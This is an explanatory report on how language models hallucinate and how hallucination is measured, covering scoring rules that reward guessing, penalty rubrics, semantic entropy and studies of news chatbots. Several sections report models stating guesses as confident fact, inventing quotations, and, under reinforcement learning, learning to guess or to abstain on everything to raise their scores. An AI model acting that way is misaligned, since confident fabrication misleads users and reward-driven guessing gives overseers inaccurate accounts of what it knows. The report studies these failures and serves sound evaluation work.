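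Of the 22 neurons that the method selected in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it did not select, so it could have picked others almost as well. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets that only partly overlapped, and no neuron appeared in the sets for all three kinds of question. The signal seems to be real but spread across many neurons, and the method picks out a few of them more or less arbitrarily.

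Switching off the selected neurons did not make the answers more accurate either. Gemma's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Cavus and colleagues count this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect, because the fall was statistically significant and switching off random neurons did not reproduce it. But switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2 per cent, more than half of the fall. The scoring also counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from the model saying "I don't know" more often, which would be a good result if the neurons cause hallucination.

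## Confidence, guessing and the option of not answering

Most tests of language models count "I don't know" as a wrong answer, as the re-test of the hallucination neurons did. This gives developers who want high scores a reason to build models that guess. Whether a guess misleads readers depends on how the model presents it, so we need to distinguish the probability a model assigns to an answer, the confidence its wording conveys, and its choice to answer or abstain.

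Users see the wording of an answer but seldom its probability, which is a number inside the program. "It opened in 1932" and "It may have opened in 1932" can come with the same probability, and a model may also decline to give an answer even when its probability is high. The table compares four hypothetical models asked when a certain bridge opened.

| Model | Chance that its answer is right | Probability inside the model | Reply | Fault |
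|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | "It opened in 1932." | The wording hides a sound estimate |
| B | 30% | 95% | "It opened in 1932." | The estimate is far too high, and the wording matches it |
| C | 30% | 30% | "Possibly 1932, but I'm not sure." | None, unless a wrong date would be costly |
| D | 90% | 90% | "I don't know." | It withholds an answer that most users would want |

If the bridge opened in a different year, A and B have hallucinated, while C and D have not. Model A could stop hallucinating without learning anything new, because its estimate is already right and it only has to express that estimate in its reply, but B would need a better estimate first.

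Good calibration does not make a model useful, either. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports a calibration error based on the confidence that models state. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0 per cent confidence each time, and have no calibration error at all. A model that answered everything correctly with 0 per cent confidence would have the worst possible one. (They count the first model as hallucinating all the time. Under the two-part definition it never does, since nobody could call those answers confident.)

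### Why guessing wins

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that guesses "September 10" for a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that says "I don't know" gets none. OpenAI uses this example to explain why the guessing model looks better than the careful one over thousands of questions.

The argument works for any question. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

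p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

which is above zero whenever p is. Kalai and colleagues prove that at least one answer always has some chance, provided that the list of plausible answers is finite and contains a correct one. Abstaining is then never the best reply, however little the model has to go on.

They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 2.6 per cent. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 63.2 per cent. Ranking the models by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

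Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards as they stood in 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Its instructions could still score a bluff above "I don't know", because a reply that does not help the user earns 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations earns 5 or 6. Many tests also use a language model to grade answers, and these models sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

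All this shows that developers have an incentive, but not how strongly they respond to it. OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations do harm when developers use scores to choose data, methods and finished models, which they surely do to some extent. But OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, so developers can act against the incentive.

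### A penalty for wrong answers

The classic remedy, familiar from school examinations, is to take points off for errors. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The expected score for answering is now

p − L(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying out gives p + Lp > L, and so

p > L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds 50 per cent. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90 per cent. Ordinary scoring has no penalty, so the threshold is zero. A model that is 60 per cent sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points for answering when the penalty is 1. When the penalty is 3, it can expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

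An examiner can get the same behaviour by rewarding abstention. If right answers earn 1 point, wrong answers nothing and abstentions 0.75, a model again maximises its expected score by answering only when it is more than 75 per cent confident. The abstention reward t that matches a penalty L for wrong answers equals the confidence threshold, L/(1 + L).

The right L depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A made-up meaning for PGGB does little harm compared with a made-up capacity limit for a lift. A "net score" that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, which sets the threshold at 50 per cent for every question. Kalai and colleagues consider a 50 per cent threshold arguably better than a threshold of zero, but not suitable everywhere.

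Kalai and colleagues propose the open rubric, a test question that states how wrong answers and abstentions will be scored. Students guess less in an exam with negative marking because the paper states the rules, but a model under a hidden penalty has to infer them. Penalties for errors have existed for decades, but telling the model about them is new. Kalai and colleagues want developers of the main benchmarks to add these instructions to their existing questions, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

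### The answer-twice experiment

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues examined whether open rubrics would lead developers to adopt methods that reduce hallucination. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the full set of SimpleQA questions, using a deliberately simple mitigation. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. The system gives the first answer if they are and abstains otherwise.

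| Model | Ordinary scoring, alone | Ordinary scoring, with mitigation | Stated penalty of 1, alone | Stated penalty of 1, with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The mitigation makes every model look worse under ordinary scoring. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 to 9 per cent of all questions, but also reduced its right answers by ten percentage points. When the question includes an explicit penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same procedure raises all four models' scores.

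Most of this gain comes from the penalty, whether or not the model is told about it. When the researchers subtracted a point for each error without telling the models, the mitigation still raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty also helped models without the mitigation, because they abstained more often. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

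Kalai and colleagues report that the mitigation also helps when the rubric states that there is no penalty, with Gemini 3 Pro's score rising from 0.71 to 0.73. But abstaining is pointless in that condition, so the model instead picks the better of its two answers. The result shows that a second attempt can be useful under any scoring rule, which is a weaker claim than saying the abstaining method does better under all of them.

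With stated penalties (L) of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the mitigation, worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to everything. A negative score means that fewer than 75 per cent of the answers a model chose to give were right at L = 3, and fewer than 90 per cent at L = 9. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, with one exception, but not nearly enough. A model that accurately estimated its chances of being right and followed the rule could expect to score at least zero, so the negative scores are good evidence of overconfidence.

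Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal is open to the objection that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone asking a chatbot about a drug dose does not add "abstain unless you are 90 per cent sure". A model might learn to obey stated thresholds but still guess when none is stated. The experiment does not test for this because it involved no training. The makers of a medical chatbot could write a threshold into its standing instructions, but a general assistant gets questions of every kind and has to judge the stakes from the question itself. Ordinary questions with hidden penalties would test that judgement, if people could agree on suitable penalties. The scheme also does not yet accommodate hedged replies like model C's, which users would often find most helpful.

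### Semantic entropy

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed a method called semantic entropy, which samples several answers to the same question and measures how widely their meanings vary. A model tends to repeat the same answer when it has a fact firmly stored and to vary its answers when it is guessing.

Suppose we ask a model ten times when our bridge opened, letting it pick its words at random each time. First we put replies with the same meaning into one group, so that "1932" and "It opened in 1932" go together. In practice another model does the sorting, and it treats two replies as equivalent if each implies the other. Say that six replies give 1932, three give 1934 and one gives 1928. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

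H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.3 bits

Ten replies that all gave the same year would have an entropy of 0, and ten replies that each gave a different year would have an entropy of log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A developer picks a cut-off, for instance 1 bit, and has the system abstain when the entropy is higher. With that cut-off, the system would abstain if all ten years differed, but it would answer if nine replies gave 1932 and one gave 1934, because the entropy would be about 0.47 bits.

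Answers must be grouped by meaning, because ten differently worded sentences that all give 1932 would score 3.3 bits instead of 0 if we compared them as strings of letters. Models often reword their answers. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text only 34 per cent of the time across different settings for picking words, although the type of error the researchers assigned stayed the same 85 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday do differ in meaning, so their entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, the highest that three replies can have.

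The method misses any falsehood that a model repeats consistently. If all ten replies give the same wrong year, the entropy is zero, as it would be if they all gave the right one. Popular misconceptions, which the training text repeats, are therefore among the hardest errors to catch this way.

The answer-twice experiment gives an idea of how common such errors are, because a wrong answer normally gets past that mitigation only if the model gives it twice. Going by the published scores, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got past it, as did about two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had already abstained on about a third of the questions without any mitigation, which may be why so many of its remaining errors were stable.

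Kim and colleagues found something similar for confabulations, the errors that persisted through every rewording with no sign of doubt. The seven uncertainty-based methods they tested missed 34 per cent of these errors at first. Few remained once an instruction invited the models to say "I don't know", but the methods missed half of those. The methods varied widely, and a persistent error could be a different wrong answer each time, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well semantic entropy would do. The methods that used activity inside the network caught persistent errors best, presumably because the text contained no sign of them.

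### How often current models hallucinate

A useful test for this question has to report errors and abstentions separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, does so in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for models current in late 2026. The test's questions cover law, health, business, software engineering, science and the humanities. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a program writes the questions from reliable documents and people only review them.

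The test's net score is the penalty rule with L = 1, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" is

wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer.

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
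| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Maximum | About 57% (calculated) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |

The GPT-6.2 rates come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from its accuracy of 79 per cent and its net score of 67, both the highest on the test. These scores imply that it answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, out of the 21 per cent it did not get right, which gives a rate of about 57 per cent. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere between 51 and 63 per cent.

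The rate of 57 per cent means that when Claude Fable 5.2 lacks the right answer, it is more likely to give a wrong one than to decline to answer. It does not mean that most of what the model writes is false, since about 87 per cent of the answers it gave were right.

Gemini 4 nearly always abstains in that situation, and gets fewer questions right as a result. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores on the test, the lowest of which is 64. A model with a hallucination rate of 4 per cent would reach 64 by getting about 65 per cent of the questions right, so neither Gemini model can have got much more than 65 per cent right. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful an error is. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while a model with Gemini's hallucination rate and 60 per cent right answers would score about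 46.

A model does not have to be strong to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8 per cent. OpenAI anticipated this with the example of a question in Māori. A small model that cannot read Māori can decline to answer, whereas a model that can read a little has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

Rates from different tests cannot be compared, partly because researchers divide by different totals. The same SimpleQA answers from the two OpenAI models above yield three quite different rates:

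| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 21% | 77% |
| Questions the model answered | 57% | 79% |
| Questions the model did not get right | 25% | 97% |

The first row suggests that GPT-5-mini hallucinates about a quarter as often as o4-mini, while the second suggests that the two are fairly close. Both rows are correct. A reader deciding whether to trust an answer that a model has already given needs the second row. The third row is the one to use for choosing a model that declines to answer when it should.

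Test designers often select questions that are hard for models, so error rates on tests are a poor guide to error rates in everyday use. Access to web search and the wording of the instructions can also change the results greatly. Even on the same test, results can differ with the settings. For example, OpenAI had earlier reported that the small GPT-5 reasoning model abstained on 52 per cent of SimpleQA questions and answered 26 per cent wrongly, compared with 63 and 21 per cent in the later run.

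Exposure to published questions during training, a common worry about benchmarks, does not seem to distort AA-Omniscience scores much. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions across 86 models and found an average difference of 0.2 points in net score.

### Have the rates fallen?

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Fable 5.2 now gives more than six right answers for each wrong one, on a version of the test from which the company has removed questions that had become too easy. Models can plainly answer more questions correctly than before, but it is less clear whether they have become better at identifying the questions they can't answer correctly.

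Reasoning did not turn out to make hallucination worse in general. There was concern in spring 2025 that it did, after OpenAI reported that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini made more false statements about people than the older o1. That September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when it reasoned, and the SimpleQA results above show how much more often its small version abstained.

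The improvement was not steady, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, had a hallucination rate of 92 per cent on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had a rate of 51 per cent with no loss of accuracy, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59 per cent comes from the revised test, so it does not prove that hallucination increased. But the revision removed questions that nearly every model gets right, which should affect accuracy much more than the hallucination rate, so some of the rise may be real.

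Anthropic's models moved the other way in the same month. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 per cent of the questions. It got 67.2 per cent right, compared with 65.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each rose by about 1.8 points, so the net scores were level. The newer model is better on accuracy alone, but with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer the older model would score higher, at about −1 compared with −4.

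### Training a model to abstain

The penalty rule can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. A model that earns a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise will learn to guess, for the reason given above. If it instead loses L points for each wrong answer, it scores highest by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below L/(1 + L). This assumes the model can estimate that chance. A model that gets most of its training questions wrong may learn to abstain on everything, especially if the penalty is large, because that is the quickest way to raise its score. It then has no more right answers to learn from.

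Another approach rewards well-judged confidence. The model gives an answer together with a number c between 0 and 1 for how sure it is. It loses (1 − c)² points if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected loss is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The slope of this expression with respect to c is 2(c − p), so the loss is smallest when c equals p, and the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right. Alone, this reward has the flaw that Kalai and colleagues found in calibration error, since a model that is always wrong and always reports 0 has zero loss. Adding one point for each right answer fixes this. The best expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. Users or developers can then set their own confidence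 threshold, which a model trained on one fixed penalty does not allow.

What does caution cost in unanswered questions? Kalai and colleagues supply the figures for an estimate, because they also ran GPT-5-mini with an instruction to make its best guess. Its abstentions fell from 63.2 to 1.5 per cent. Right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points, to 21.8 per cent, and wrong ones by 55.9 points. So the guesses that it normally withholds would be right only about one time in ten, and any penalty above roughly 0.1 makes it worth withholding them. (With this instruction it also overtook o4-mini, which scored 20.2 per cent.)

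That trade is worthwhile for the wrong answers it avoids, but a user who gets no answer to six questions in ten may well go elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the trade can be less severe, since a model that abstains only when it would have been wrong loses no correct answers. It is uncertain how much of its improvement came from rewards for abstaining, because comparing two commercial models cannot isolate the effect of one training change. There is also pressure to answer more often, and audits of chatbots on news topics, discussed later, found that refusals became rarer.

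A well-trained threshold also depends on facts staying as they were in the training text. That text can justify 95 per cent confidence that someone is a minister, even if that person resigned last week.

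## Questions about events newer than the model

If a minister resigns after a model's training text was collected and a user asks who the minister is now, the model can answer from the old text, search the web or decline to answer.

The gap between the end of a model's training text and the present is usually far longer than a week. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) lists the knowledge cutoffs of six chatbots tested in February 2026. GPT-5's training text ended in September 2024, ten months before its release and more than sixteen months before the test. The cutoff was November 2024 for Grok 4, January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Gemini 3 models, and October 2023 for the older GPT-4o mini.

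An answer based on old text may once have been correct. In late May 2025, journalists asked several chatbots "Who is the Pope?" for a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Francis had died in April, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reproduces replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that all name Francis, although Copilot's reply also gives the date of his death.

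Semantic entropy cannot detect such an error, because the model will probably name Francis every time. The wording of the question doesn't help either, since "Who is the Pope?" is the same before and after a conclave.

Developers therefore include information about dates in a chatbot's standing instructions. Suzgun and colleagues compare the two sets of instructions that have been published, from Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic gives Claude a cutoff date and instructs it to tell the user when later events may have changed the answer. xAI's instructions for Grok include the sentence "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff", which can be true only of a system that searches. Suzgun and colleagues do not claim that this wording explains any difference in accuracy.

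Chatbots rarely refuse to answer. In the EBU study they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in an earlier round by the BBC. They often answered even though their searches had not found the answer.

### Four steps of a search

A chatbot that searches has to write a query, rely on a search engine's ranking, read what comes back and write a reply. Each step can introduce errors.

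The model first turns the user's question into search terms. If these are too general or in the wrong language, the search may return nothing useful, which is called retrieval failure. In tests by Suzgun and colleagues, this was most common among the errors on Russian questions, where models often found a different story about the same person or organisation and answered from that.

Next, the search engine ranks the pages, and the model reads only some of them. A page can rank highly and still be out of date. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a reply in which Copilot said NATO had 30 members and left out Sweden. Copilot had quoted a 2023 news story accurately, but Sweden joined in 2024. A page can also be current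 and on topic but lack the fact in question. If the model answers correctly from such a page, the error is source divergence, because the page does not support the answer.

A model can misread a page after finding it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked up the budget of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry* and found "less than CDN$5 million" an episode in one source and "about $3.6 million" in another. These are the same sum in Canadian and US dollars, but the model gave the budget as 3.6 million Canadian dollars. Models also attach facts to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, although the page it cited named her.

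Finally, the model writes its reply, and it can follow its training text or its own reasoning instead of what it has just read. Perplexity changed most of a trade union leader's words but still put them in quotation marks. In a multiple-choice test, GPT-5 chose option A and then explained that the right answer was option D.

### Two weeks of same-day news

Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots, each using its own web search, on fresh news from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services, which publish in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day for each service, in the language of the articles. Each question asked for one detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and offered five options. The wrong options were often close to the right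 one. Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions, which gave 12,600 answers.

| Model | All questions | US and Canada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |
| Average | 88.1% | 91.3% | 79.3% |

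These are high scores. On an earlier test with weekly news questions, the best systems managed about 60 per cent in 2022 and a little over 80 per cent in 2024. The differences between models matter to users, though. Someone relying on Gemini 3 Flash would meet an error about once in 22 questions, and someone relying on GPT-5 about once in seven. (Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, so its narrow lead over Grok 4 may not mean much.)

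Every model did worst in Hindi, averaging 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other five services. French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish were all within 2.4 points of English, so a general weakness outside English cannot be the reason. The models also seemed to understand Hindi without trouble, but in answers to Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

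Two features of the test probably exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education stories, and the models did worse on these topics in every language. Hindi still trailed when the researchers compared questions on the same topic. All the queries also came from servers in the United States, where a search engine may favour English pages, so a user in India might get better results.

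The chatbots were much more accurate when they were given answer options. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues asked them one day's questions both with and without options. Across 850 pairs of answers, accuracy was 86.9 per cent with options and between 70 and 71 per cent without them. Without options, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell by about 11 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 22.

Lucky guesses explain only a little of this. Suppose a model finds the answer to a share k of the questions and picks one of the five options at random for the rest. Its score will be

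k + (1 − k)/5

and a score of 86.9 per cent gives k = 83.6 per cent. So blind guessing adds about three points. Most of the remaining gap presumably arises because the options show the model what sort of detail to look for and let it rule some out.

When a question had five options and none was "I can't tell", a chatbot that had found nothing had to guess or lose the point. Without options, it could reply "I could not find this", but the graders marked that wrong too, a scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues object to. The 29 to 30 per cent of answers that failed therefore include abstentions, and the published figures do not separate these from false statements, so the failure rate cannot be used as a hallucination rate.

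### How much the search contributes

The models' high scores depend on web search. When Suzgun and colleagues switched it off for the US and Canada questions, accuracy fell by between 31 percentage points (GPT-5) and 46 (Grok 4). Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 out of 25 daily questions.

More surprisingly, the models still got 51 to 61 per cent right, when random guessing would give 20, even though their training text ended more than a year before most of the articles appeared. But an article about a new event also contains many old facts. One question asked which department houses India's foreign intelligence service, and another asked how many viewers *Dawson's Creek*, an American series that ended in 2003, had averaged. A model may also know enough about a continuing story to make a good guess at the latest development.

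The headline scores therefore only roughly measure accuracy on new facts. Grok 4 missed 3.2 per cent of the US and Canada questions with search and 48.8 per cent without it. If all its remaining errors were on questions it could not answer unaided, it got about 93 per cent of those right with search. The same estimate for GPT-5 is about 73 per cent. This rough estimate is pessimistic because some of the errors may have been on questions the model could answer without searching, but it suggests that GPT-5's headline score of 88.6 per cent overstates its accuracy on new facts.

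The conditions were also favourable because the BBC is a large and trusted publisher, and other outlets repeat much of its reporting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited a BBC page, perhaps because the BBC restricts automated access to its site, but it still answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly from other sources. Questions about a story that only one small local paper has covered would be harder. The questions in the main test also contained no false premises. The same systems did far worse when the researchers added one, as the next section explains.

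### Where the errors came from

The six chatbots made 1,497 errors. Three language models sorted these into eight categories by majority vote.

| Category | Errors | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | The source covered the topic but gave different details |
| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | The model had the right information but its reply was malformed |
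| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | The model replaced what it had read with its own reasoning |
| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, place or body |
| Misreading | 49 | 3.3% | The model had the right source but took the wrong answer from it |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | The model confused dates or gave old information |
| Dropped qualifier | 23 | 1.5% | The model lost a word such as "proposed" |

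The first two rows account for 71.5 per cent of the errors. Once a chatbot had the right page, it nearly always found the right answer. Misreading, entity misbinding, confused dates and dropped qualifiers add up to 166 errors, or 1.3 per cent of the 12,600 answers.

Suzgun and colleagues sum this up as a failure of retrieval rather than reasoning, which slightly oversimplifies the problem, as they partly concede. The model writes the query and chooses which page to trust, and both take judgement. A better search engine would not help a model that searches for the wrong thing. The error labels are also approximate. All three judges agreed on only 54.5 per cent of the errors, and for 141 errors no two agreed, so a fixed order of priority decided the category.

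Some answers marked wrong may not be errors, because the test measures agreement with a BBC article. The article on *Dawson's Creek* gave an average of about six million viewers. Grok 4 took the figures for each season from Wikipedia, calculated a weighted average of 4.95 million and answered five million. The test marked this wrong, although Suzgun and colleagues accept that a careful model might reasonably refine a rounded figure in this way.

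### The Indian mariners

One Hindi question asked what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. BBC Hindi had reported 7 per cent, while English-language maritime sources give 10 to 12 per cent. GPT-5's answer of about 10 per cent, which cited a page on the Sagar Sandesh site, was marked wrong.

This answer has no obvious faulty step. The model searched for the right topic and reported a figure in line with the maritime sources. But it did not find the article behind the question, which gives a figure with a different scope and date. The question did not mention the BBC or explain whom to count, so a careful person could also have answered 10 per cent. Still, the answer would not have helped a reader who had seen 7 per cent on BBC Hindi and wanted to check it. A better reply would have given both figures and explained what each one covers.

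Suzgun and colleagues say that source divergence is not hallucination "in the conventional sense", because the model has not made anything up. The two-part definition used here leads to the same verdict on the mariners, but for a different reason. If the cited page supports the claim, the statement can be a hallucination only if it is false, and the test does not establish that it is false, only that ten per cent differs from the number in one article.

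Other answers based on the wrong source are plainly false. When asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods, GPT-5 gave a total of 50,000. It cited two articles with that figure, which was probably an earlier count. BBC Arabic reported about 180,000. Under the two-part definition, GPT-5's answer is a hallucination, although a source supports it. An answer can be both a source divergence and a hallucination, because the first term describes how it went wrong and the second describes the result.

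Because 50,000 was not among the options, GPT-5 made a further error by choosing 10,000, which neither article supported. In an ordinary conversation, the user would have seen only the outdated count.

### Before and after a fact check

For every question in the BBC test, at least one reliable article with the answer was already online. When a false claim has only just begun to spread, there may be no such article. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this situation in a trial that began in February 2026. Shortly before publishing a fact check, its reporters wrote a neutral question about the claim and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models, then asked again after publication.

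In the first five months they identified 39 major errors, most involving pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok and ChatGPT misidentified a fire in Glasgow as one in Tel Aviv. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs. The links it provided led to fake news articles.

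Models often corrected their answers after fact checks were published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture did so, as did those that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election victory celebration. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's article to correct their answers about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II space mission, but two other Gemini models continued to call it real.

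In one case, Grok corrected an error but introduced another. Full Fact asked it whether Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the United Kingdom. Grok correctly answered that he had not, but falsely added that Mamdani had accused the country of having "lost its moral compass". After the fact check appeared, Grok dropped the invented remark but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. This error looks like a result of the model's training cutoff. Grok 4's training text ended in November 2024, before Mamdani's election, and the model may have relied on it even while using a new article for the rest of the answer.

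Google objected that Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel" that most people never see. It added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. The complaint about age is fair for the two Gemini 2.5 models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also made several of the errors. The retest is weak evidence of how the website would have answered while the claims were new, because it took place after the fact checks had appeared.

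OpenAI also replied that the developer channel differs from the normal ChatGPT experience. Suzgun and colleagues used developer channels too, so the same caution applies to their scores. OpenAI's stronger objection is that Full Fact's questions contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files themselves, so a model may have had to judge a picture it could not open. If so, it should have told the user. Calling the picture real was a hallucination with or without access to the file, but the trial may be poor evidence of how well these models judge pictures they can examine.

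The chatbots' failure rate in the trial is unknown because Full Fact did not publish the number of questions. The published list of 39 has 33 entries from before publication and six from after, and many entries name more than one chatbot. The 33 earlier entries cover 60 wrong answers. If the reporters had asked five models about 100 claims, 12 per cent of the 500 answers would have been wrong. With 400 claims, the rate would have been 3 per cent. Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark, beginning with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

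### Why the published rates differ so much

Two larger studies do report rates, and both look far worse than Suzgun and colleagues' 95 per cent accuracy for the best models.

In the EBU study, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Of the 2,709 answers they rated, 45 per cent had at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. Problems with sources were the most common, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini had a significant problem in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. Each of the four chatbots had significant accuracy problems in between 18 and 22 per cent of its answers.

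Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, gave 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and published the results in May 2026. Its *Introducing NewsBench* reports that about 30 per cent of the 12,542 answers contained at least one factual error. The share was nearly 36 per cent for answers about elections, and nearly 52 per cent for Grok's election answers, according to a Bloomberg story in The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI's headline figure, that 90 per cent of election answers failed, also counts political bias and poor choice of sources as failures.

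| Test | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| BBC questions, five options | Wrong option for one detail | 12% |
| BBC questions, no options | Wrong detail, or no answer | 29–30% |
| Broadcasters' study | Significant problem with accuracy | 20% |
| Broadcasters' study | Significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| NewsBench, all topics | At least one factual error | 30% |
| NewsBench, elections | At least one factual error | 36% |
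| NewsBench, elections | Factual error, bias or poor source | 90% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the unit of counting. The BBC questions ask for one detail, while an ordinary answer about the news contains many. Suppose that each atomic claim in an answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that an answer with n claims contains at least one error is

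1 − 0.95ⁿ

If a chatbot is right about single facts 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that an answer contains at least one error is 5 per cent for one claim, 30 per cent for seven and 37 per cent for nine. Such a chatbot could produce the error rates that Forum AI found even if its answers were only a paragraph long. Real errors are not independent, since one bad source can spoil several claims at once, so the formula shows that the results are compatible but doesn't prove that length is the whole explanation.

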